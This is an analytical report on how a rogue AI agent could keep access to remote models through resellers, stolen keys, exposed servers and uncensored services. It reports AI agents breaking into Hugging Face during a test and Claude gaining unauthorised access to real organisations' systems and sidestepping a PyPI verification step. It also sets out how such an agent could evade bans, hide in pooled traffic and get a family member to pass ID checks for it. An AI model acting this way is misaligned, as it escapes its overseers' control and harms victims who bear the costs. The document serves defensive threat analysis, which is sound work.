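Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, one was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic banned the accounts in every case and that only one case, a distillation case, involved a Fable or Mythos model.

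Anthropic's strongest models are nearly absent from the report, perhaps because their stricter safeguards work or because attackers found the cheaper models good enough. Fable 5 also came out in June, so it was available for less than three of the nine months, and the report can't include misuse that Anthropic missed.

Missing cases also distort estimates of detection time. Suppose a provider catches five of ten rogue agents after 5 days each, and the other five are still running after 100 days. The average detection time in the provider's records would be 5 days, but the average for all ten would be at least 52.5 days.

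### Complete logs and late discovery

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. OpenAI had far better records of these agents than it would have of a customer's agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. METR notes that these data missed only a small fraction of the relevant activity. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy think tank, covers the public disclosures.

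| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7–8 July | OpenAI launched the test runs. On the evening of the 8th, agents that were supposed to be isolated began using their main message board |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face began, and about 700 agents eventually took part |
| 12–13 July | Many runs ended and activity fell |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected and contained an AI agent in its systems |
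| 21 July | Hugging Face and OpenAI jointly attributed the intrusion to OpenAI's models |

Hugging Face appears to have noticed the intrusion first, with substantial help from its AI-based defences. IST gives no date for the detection, but it happened no later than 16 July. It is also unclear when OpenAI's staff first saw a problem, because METR's review did not cover the company's own investigation.

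IST reports that Hugging Face's reconstruction contains about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. That period is longer than the attack METR dates from 11 July, and the reconstruction may include earlier steps. METR doesn't know why so many agents stopped early on 12 July, so the fall in activity isn't evidence that anyone intervened.

The logs were detailed enough for investigators to reconstruct events, but nobody was monitoring the agents in real time. IST also notes that some safety classifiers were off. Customers' requests normally go through such classifiers, so a provider might react faster to a customer's agent. But the provider would see only that agent's remote calls, not the kind of messages and reasoning that OpenAI had stored.

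At the end of July, Anthropic also reported that a review of 141,006 runs of its own tests had found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, about three months before Anthropic disclosed it. Hugging Face may also have been better able to detect an intrusion than most victims would be. IST suggests that an AI company already using AI for defence could detect one more easily than most organisations. The difference would presumably be far greater for a family.

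### Identity checks

On 8 July 2026, Anthropic began requiring personal account holders to show photo ID and take a selfie when it suspects abuse or underage use, according to *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026). Corporate and API customers are exempt. A harness usually calls a hosted model with an API key, so a rogue agent would most likely not face the check.

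After the distillation campaigns, Anthropic strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes fraudsters had exploited most often. It offers its Mythos models only to approved partners, so an agent couldn't gain access to them just by opening another account.

IST describes one of Anthropic's own incidents, in which Claude got around a check while registering with PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI required an email address, and getting one required a phone number. Claude tried and failed to get money to pay for a number, then found a free email provider and completed the registration. A photo and a selfie would probably be harder to supply. The models in AISI's 2025 replication tests failed a simulated identity check completely, though newer models may do better.

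An agent that uses a family's existing account might not have to pass the check itself. The request would go to the family member who owns the account, who could reasonably assume it was routine and comply. That would restore the agent's access and make the account look more trustworthy.

Lawful users have to give identity documents to Persona, the company that runs the check, possibly because of a false alarm. *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* also reports that Anthropic lowered its standard for sharing personal information and conversations with the police, from a formal subpoena to its own "good faith belief".

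Some people also lose their accounts by mistake. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or about 3% of appeals and 0.12% of all bans. The true error rate is probably higher, because some wrongly banned people don't appeal or lack the evidence to persuade the reviewer. If Anthropic reversed the same share of its 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, it would have restored more than 13,000 wrongly banned accounts.

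### Sharing and legal duties

When one company bans an agent, others may still serve it unless the first company warns them. Anthropic shared technical indicators from the distillation campaigns with other AI laboratories, cloud companies and authorities. Industry partners had also seen some of the same actors on their own services and helped Anthropic identify them.

To use Claude Fable 5 through Google Cloud, a customer must agree to share prompts and responses with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. A rogue agent that bought access to the model from both Google and Anthropic would have two accounts, but Anthropic could examine the traffic from both.

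Sharing could therefore cut off several of an agent's routes to remote models at once, but it could also make mistakes more harmful. If several companies acted on one company's false alarm, a lawful customer might lose access to all their services at once and have to appeal to each company separately. Sharing payment details or network addresses instead of whole conversations can reduce the loss of privacy, but a home's IP address can still point to the wrong person.

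United States law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of such content in the second half of 2025. OpenAI keeps images flagged as such material for human review, even when a customer's contract otherwise rules out retention. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes how the company detects violations and acts against accounts on the parts of its service that the Act covers.

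US agencies can also ask a provider to preserve an account's data for 90 days. Anthropic points out that such a request doesn't by itself require it to disclose anything. But the request could keep evidence about an agent from being deleted after the usual 30 days. After the Hugging Face incident, a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records.

None of these duties requires a provider to look for an agent that nobody controls, or to warn other providers when it finds one. They apply when the agent's requests contain a particular kind of illegal material or when an authority has already identified a specific account. A provider that found a rogue agent asking ordinary programming questions would mostly have to decide for itself whom to tell.

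Governments can cut off access much more broadly, as the US government did in June when it barred users abroad from Fable 5. Such a ban is an imprecise way to stop rogue agents. It blocks many lawful users, and if the provider enforced it by network address, an agent on a computer in an American home would still look like a permitted customer.

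## Resellers, aggregators and uncensored hosted models

An agent banned by one company can try to buy access to the same model from someone else. Businesses and criminals both sell access to models that other companies run, often at a steep discount. Many of these sellers get their answers from the same sources, so an agent that spreads its requests across them could still be blocked at those sources.

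### Where else an agent could get answers

Unlike licensed aggregators such as OpenRouter, unauthorised resellers don't disclose where requests go. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, call these resellers "shadow APIs". They searched the code behind academic papers and found 17 such services, which appeared in 187 papers. Individuals who gave no clear identity ran 15 of the 17. Most of the papers' authors work in places such as China, where some frontier developers don't sell access, so using a reseller is weak evidence of criminal intent.

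Some resellers collect accounts through fraudulent sign-ups, which Okta, a company that sells sign-in software, treats as a breach of AI providers' terms. Others use stolen keys and login sessions, which Okta treats as plainly illegal.

Two other sources of remote models don't involve a frontier developer. People who run open-weight models on their own servers sometimes leave those servers open to the internet, and some businesses sell access to open-weight models that no longer refuse requests.

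| Source of answers | Who can read the prompts | Who can cut access | What capability the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed aggregator | The aggregator and the upstream provider | Either of them | None, if it buys the same model |
| Unauthorised reseller | The reseller and the upstream provider | Either of them, or a cloud company whose accounts the reseller uses | None if the reseller is honest, possibly a lot if it substitutes a cheaper model |
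| Service running on stolen access | The service, the upstream provider and perhaps the victim | Any of these | The same risk, plus outages when victims revoke keys |
| Exposed private server | The server's owner | The owner, or the company that hosts or connects the machine | Most of the benefit, because the models are usually small |
| Uncensored hosted model | The operator | The operator or its hosting company | The gap between an open-weight model and the frontier |

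### Access at someone else's expense

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, worked on several LLMjacking cases in 2026, at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport. Charges passed $100,000 in a day in some cases and reached $1 million at some companies before anyone revoked the access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. Some of the criminals have begun to specialise in breaking into companies' cloud accounts, and others in running what Google calls "LLM Mixers", which pool the stolen access and resell it to subscribers.

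One of these mixers is Jet Night, the resale service mentioned earlier, whose outages probably came from victims revoking their keys. Help Net Security reports that it charges about $60 a month for unlimited use. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, so Google thinks Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys. One of its suppliers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. That is about $2 a call, 17 times the cost of a Fable 5.2 call in the earlier budget, probably because many of the requests were very long.

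In 2026, Okta found a service called Poison Claude selling Claude models for 5 to 15% of the official price. Its advertisements said it instead used the free credits that cloud companies give to new accounts, such as $100 from Amazon, and routed customers' requests through a pool of those accounts. A status page that the operators had left public listed 881 users, 872 of them active. The service was small, but Okta found more than half a dozen like it and thinks they are a fraction of the total. Chinese-language services appear to be more numerous and much larger.

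Pillar Security measured attacks on the supply side with honeypots, decoy servers that record what intruders do. It captured 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) traces the main campaign to a marketplace that resells more than 30 providers' models at 40 to 60% off. The 35,000 sessions overstate the demand for stolen models, because by late January 60% of the attack traffic came from a separate campaign that seemed to be looking for a way into companies' internal systems.

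Discounts like these would make hard reasoning much cheaper for an agent running on household devices. At the official price, its 3,000 monthly calls to Fable 5.2 cost $360, which is the bandwidth income from 36 households. Poison Claude's discount would reduce that to between $18 and $54, the income from two to six households. A Jet Night subscription would require the income from six. But Poison Claude listed only Opus and Sonnet models, which are weaker than Fable.

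Some sellers also promise a free replacement if an AI company blocks the account they sold, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times article. That keeps R, the replacement time, close to zero as long as the seller stays in business and has accounts left. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* reports that average prices for AI accounts on underground forums more than doubled in 2026. Stricter enforcement may be reducing supply, but growing demand would also explain the increase.

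### The theft of METR's key

In March 2026, an attacker stole an API key from METR and used it for three weeks. A METR researcher was running agents on a personal server, and a software fault had silently switched off the server's sign-in check. The attacker found the server and got an agent there to reveal the key. METR (2026) estimates that the stolen use would have cost about $600,000, although the model's developer had given METR the credits for free.

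METR gives several reasons why nobody noticed sooner. Its experiments already used large numbers of tokens and produced so many spurious errors that staff were used to seeing them. The usage dashboard didn't show rate-limited requests to everyone. METR wasn't paying for the tokens, so it received no bill that might have alerted staff, and at the time it couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key.

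Although this thief used an average of $29,000 worth of credits a day, the theft lasted three weeks, far longer than the one day the botnet described earlier kept its leaked credentials. But METR is an unusual victim because its use is heavy and irregular. A company with a steady monthly bill would probably have noticed theft on this scale within days.

### Counting upstream providers

Okta's evidence suggests that the reseller Poison Claude used accounts on Amazon's cloud and that another reseller, Ecomagent, used Google's. OpenRouter offers a third, lawful route to Claude. An agent that bought Claude from all three would still get every answer from one developer's model, so defenders should count independent upstream providers rather than sellers when judging how easily an agent could lose its access.

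Whether sellers with the same upstream provider fail together depends on what that provider can recognise. If it bans one account in a reseller's pool, the reseller uses another and the agent may be unaffected. If it identifies every account in the pool, the agent has to change seller. If it recognises the agent's requests, perhaps from instructions that the harness repeats in every prompt, it can refuse them whichever seller passes them on.

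Suppose that an upstream provider accepts the agent's requests for a share u of the time, and that each of m sellers works for a share s of the time. If failures are independent:

availability = u × [1 − (1 − s)ᵐ]

Adding sellers brings the part in brackets closer to 1, but availability can never exceed u. An agent that also uses a second upstream provider loses access only when both routes fail. With u at 50% and s at 70%, both invented figures, the results are:

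| Sellers | Upstream providers | Share of the time the agent has access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 35% |
| 3 | 1 | 49% |
| 10 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 2, with five sellers each | 75% |
| 10 | 5, with two sellers each | 95% |

Going from three sellers to ten adds only one percentage point if they all resell the same company's model. Splitting those ten sellers between two upstream providers adds another 25 percentage points.

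Even separate upstream providers aren't fully independent, since Anthropic shares some of its findings with industry partners. Sellers may also share software. Eleven of the 17 shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues identified ran on open-source gateway programs, mainly OneAPI and its offshoot NewAPI, so a serious flaw in one program could affect several sellers at once.

A seller's brand can hide which model is answering. A study of 163 discussions on 21 cybercrime forums found that many criminal AI products passed questions to a mainstream model with a jailbreak prompt, which is text meant to get around the model's refusals (Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* (2026)). The security company Rapid7 also doubts that most criminal services have their own models, and lists wrappers around commercial services and adapted open-weight models among the usual alternatives.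 According to TechRadar, the intruder behind the backdoor in Google's November report also put an invented brand on an interface to several frontier models.

An agent might therefore buy an "uncensored" service as a backup for GPT and lose both on the same day because the service also ran on GPT. MJ Rathbun's operator, who reported switching between different providers' models, would have had more independent routes to a remote model.

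### What pooling hides from the provider

When a reseller sends many customers' requests through one account, the upstream provider has trouble telling the customers apart. In May 2026, an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests through a company's compromised cloud account in two minutes, before throttling limited the traffic. Business Standard's *LLMJacking* reports that many appeared to come from the intruder's own customers, because they varied in length and went to several models in several regions. The provider would have seen only the victim's account, without the payment details, IP address or history it has for a direct customer.

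A single agent is very hard to notice in that much traffic. Jet Night's supplier made 500,000 calls in eight hours. An agent that escalates 100 times a day would have made about 33 in that time, or one call in 15,000.

The same traffic also makes the account conspicuous. If screening flags 0.1% of requests, the illustrative rate used earlier, the agent using its own account would get its first flag after 10 days on average. An account used as heavily as the one that supplied Jet Night would get its first flag in about a minute. The provider might close that account quickly, but it would learn little from the flag about which customer to look for.

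The upstream provider can still see the content of pooled requests, so it can refuse a plainly harmful one. But pooling makes it much harder for the provider to connect requests that look harmless separately.

### What the reseller can do with the traffic

The reseller can read everything it passes on. Okta warns that an operator might leak customers' prompts, sell them or use the exchanges to train another model. A breach of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals, exposed about 19,000 users' emails, payment data and subscription tiers, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026). A rogue agent's prompts might contain the locations of its copies or the passwords to its accounts. Investigators who obtained a reseller's records could also use them to link requests from the same agent, which the upstream provider may be unable to do.

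A reseller can also change the model's answers. A person might notice strange advice, but a harness normally runs the tool requests that come back from the model. A dishonest reseller could take control of the agent, or of the computer it runs on, by adding a command to an answer. A lawful owner who connects a personal agent to a discount service faces the same danger.

Resellers can cheat more simply by supplying a cheaper model than the one they advertise. Zhang and colleagues compared three popular shadow APIs with the official services. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% correctly through Google but only about 37% through the three resellers. The researchers also fingerprinted 24 endpoints by sending them carefully chosen questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed this identity check, and another three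 differed substantially from the official model.

A failed check is evidence of substitution but not proof, because fingerprinting is probabilistic. The researchers don't extend the result to the other 14 services. The result may not apply well to services that run on stolen keys, since a seller whose victim pays for the tokens saves nothing by using a cheaper model. Very low prices are still a reason for suspicion. Bitsight, a security company, found a reseller offering the open-weight model GLM for 5 cents per million input tokens, compared with $1.12 from the official service.

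A weak local agent would struggle to detect a substituted model because it asks for help with the steps it can't judge. In the earlier 50-step example, the agent finishes 74% of tasks when a strong remote model does the ten hard steps, and 29% when it does them itself. If 46% of its remote routes secretly led to a model no better than its own, it would finish about 53% on average. Substitutes stronger than the local model would lower the completion rate less.

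These services also close often. Four of the 17 had shut down by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote, so an agent would need to replace sellers as well as accounts.

### Exposed servers

Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models, normally accepts requests only from its own machine, but owners can open it to the internet, sometimes without a password. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports on 293 days of scanning with Censys, a company that maps devices on the internet. The scans found 175,108 reachable servers in 130 countries. Far fewer would be useful to an agent, since more than a third appeared only once and about 23,000 persistent servers accounted for most of the activity. About 5,000 were both capable and consistently available, with an average uptime of 87%.

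No AI company can revoke access to these exposed servers. If an agent could reach three of the better ones and they failed independently, at least one would be running 99.8% of the time. But their models would rarely give the agent much it couldn't work out for itself. The most common models have 8 to 14 billion parameters, and most are in 4-bit formats. At 4 bits, the memory formula gives 4 to 7 GB for their weights, which many home computers could hold. The servers would therefore help an agent on a router or a cheap phone much more than one on a gaming computer.

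Intruders who gain access to better hardware can run their own models on it. Le Café du Geek's *LLMjacking* reports that Google has seen scripts that search for exposed Ollama servers and install other models on them at the owner's expense. Google also suspects a China-linked espionage group of running models inside cloud systems the group had already breached (Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*). Like the GPUs captured by the Toronto worm, these machines would provide stronger reasoning without a model provider, but only to attackers who can break into systems with such hardware.

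So far there is only modest evidence that people use exposed servers for attacks. The cloud security company Sysdig saw someone use one to power an automated attack tool, apparently only for testing (IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*). SentinelOne and Censys found at least 201 servers with standard instructions to ignore safety rules. They could read the system prompts (standing instructions) of about a quarter of the models they observed, and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harm, according to the Reuters story in Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026). That is about 2% of all the models observed, and the true share could be higher because the other prompts weren't visible.

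### Uncensored models for sale

Customers of an uncensored hosted model can avoid refusals without relying on the frontier developers. In August 2026, a seller advertised Luciferus as a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters, at $35 to $75 a month. The security company Sophos thinks, with low confidence, that it is really built on Qwen, according to Help Net Security's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (2026). When Sophos asked for a simple program to control someone else's computer, Luciferus supplied the code, though Sophos didn't run it. If the service uses Qwen, Qwen's developer, Alibaba, can't switch it off, but the operator or its hosting company could.

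Some uncensored services offer much less. The Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University studied a service called WormGPT and found that it ran Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model (Ведомости's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026)). Most home computers could run that model without a subscription. About 200 of the service's roughly 4,000 registered accounts were paid. The researchers worked from leaked source code. Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* reports that the advertised hacking functions didn't exist. The service mostly paraphrased public articles about cybersecurity, and its hidden instructions told the model to act as though it had no restrictions.

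Removing a model's refusals makes it more willing to help but not more capable. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* describes tests of the most popular uncensored models, none of which could produce a ready-to-use attack tool. The best scripts were well organised but had critical parts that were broken or only partly worked. An agent that pays one of these services to do a step its local model can't do might get an equally broken answer.

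Beginners are the main customers for such products, and more skilled criminals seem to be turning to larger open-weight models. Bitsight followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026 and found that mentions of GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply, though forum posts are better evidence of interest than of use. People can run these models on rented servers, where no model provider checks requests or bans accounts. Flashpoint, a threat intelligence company, describes criminals moving models to private systems, where defenders can't see them. Their appeal is understandable, since open-weight models are approaching the cyber abilities of the leading closed ones, as Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports. The Positive Technologies study estimates that they lag by 5 to 13 months on such tasks.

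These larger models weaken the chokepoint more than uncensored chatbots or exposed servers do. Any company with enough hardware can host an open-weight model, and the model's developer has no control over accounts at other hosts. Ten companies serving DeepSeek V4 Pro from their own hardware are therefore ten upstream providers, and each would have to recognise the agent on its own or hear about it from another provider.

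An agent could use such a host whenever it lost the frontier model. Suppose that in the 50-step example a hosted open-weight model gets 95% of hard steps right, compared with 99% for the frontier model and 90% for the local one. It would finish 49% of tasks. If the agent can reach the frontier model only 20% of the time, its average results are:

| What the agent uses when it has no frontier access | Tasks finished |
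|---|---|
| Local model alone | 38% |
| A hosted open-weight model that is always available | 54% |
| Not applicable, because frontier access never stops | 74% |

With these invented success rates, the open-weight host gives the agent back a little under half of what it lost. That share would be higher on easier tasks and lower where the agent has to outwit defenders who use frontier models.

### What defenders can do

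Providers can search public code and files for leaked keys before criminals use them. Google has said it detects and blocks leaked keys used to access Gemini, according to Tech Newsday's *Researchers identify thousands of live Google API keys with Gemini access*. But intruders more often get in with stolen cloud credentials than with keys left in public code. An intruder who controls a company's cloud account can create new keys, and in several of Mandiant's cases the intruder turned on AI services that the company had switched off. Victims therefore need to revoke the key they know about and also watch for new keys and newly enabled services.

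Okta recommends replacing permanent keys with tokens that expire quickly. Okta sells products that do this, but the reasoning is sound. A copied token stops working even if nobody notices the theft or detects the agent, which shortens T. Expiry wouldn't stop an intruder who had also stolen the means of requesting new tokens.

Spending limits work best against heavy use. TechSpot's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes a small team that usually spent $180 a month but was charged $82,000 in 48 hours after its key was stolen. At that average rate, an automatic cutoff at ten times the usual bill would have stopped the charges in about an hour. METR has since added spending alerts where it can and now monitors its keys for unusual use.

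A spending limit might never stop an agent that makes few calls. If the same team had set its limit at $500 a month, $320 of it would have gone unused. That would pay for about 2,700 calls to Fable 5.2 at 12 cents each, or 100 calls a day for nearly a month. Crystal Morin of Sysdig likewise warns that attackers who don't use a very large number of tokens may go unnoticed. Limits could still hurt such an agent indirectly if it buys from a reseller, because resellers need a large supply of stolen access.

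Better checks on free credits would reduce the supply from fraudulent accounts. Okta found that Ecomagent attributed its low prices to startup credits, which can reach $100,000 at Anthropic and $350,000 at Google. Okta also recorded more than 105,000 automated attempts to sign up for one AI video service from 251 IP addresses. Requiring passkeys, which tie a login to a physical device, would make mass registration more expensive. But people who automate sign-ups can use residential proxies, and blocking those addresses could shut out the households that use them.

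Licensed aggregators could also agree to check the identity of suspicious customers, keep logs for a fixed period and attach a stable code to each customer's requests. An upstream provider that recognised a rogue agent could then ask the aggregator to close one account, without learning the customer's name or blocking thousands of lawful users. Customers would lose some privacy, since the code would let a provider link everything a person had asked it through the aggregator.

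Such duties would have little effect on an anonymous reseller. Pressure would have to fall on the identifiable companies that resellers rely on, and those don't always agree to help. Okta told Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, about two sites linked to Poison Claude. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of one but, as of 16 July, had declined to act against the other. The marketplace that Pillar Security investigated was still running when it published its findings in January.

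Exposed servers are harder to deal with because there may be nobody to contact. SentinelOne couldn't classify the networks of 16 to 19% of them, depending on the method. Many of the rest are on home connections, where no cloud company can disable the machine and the owner may not know that strangers can use it.
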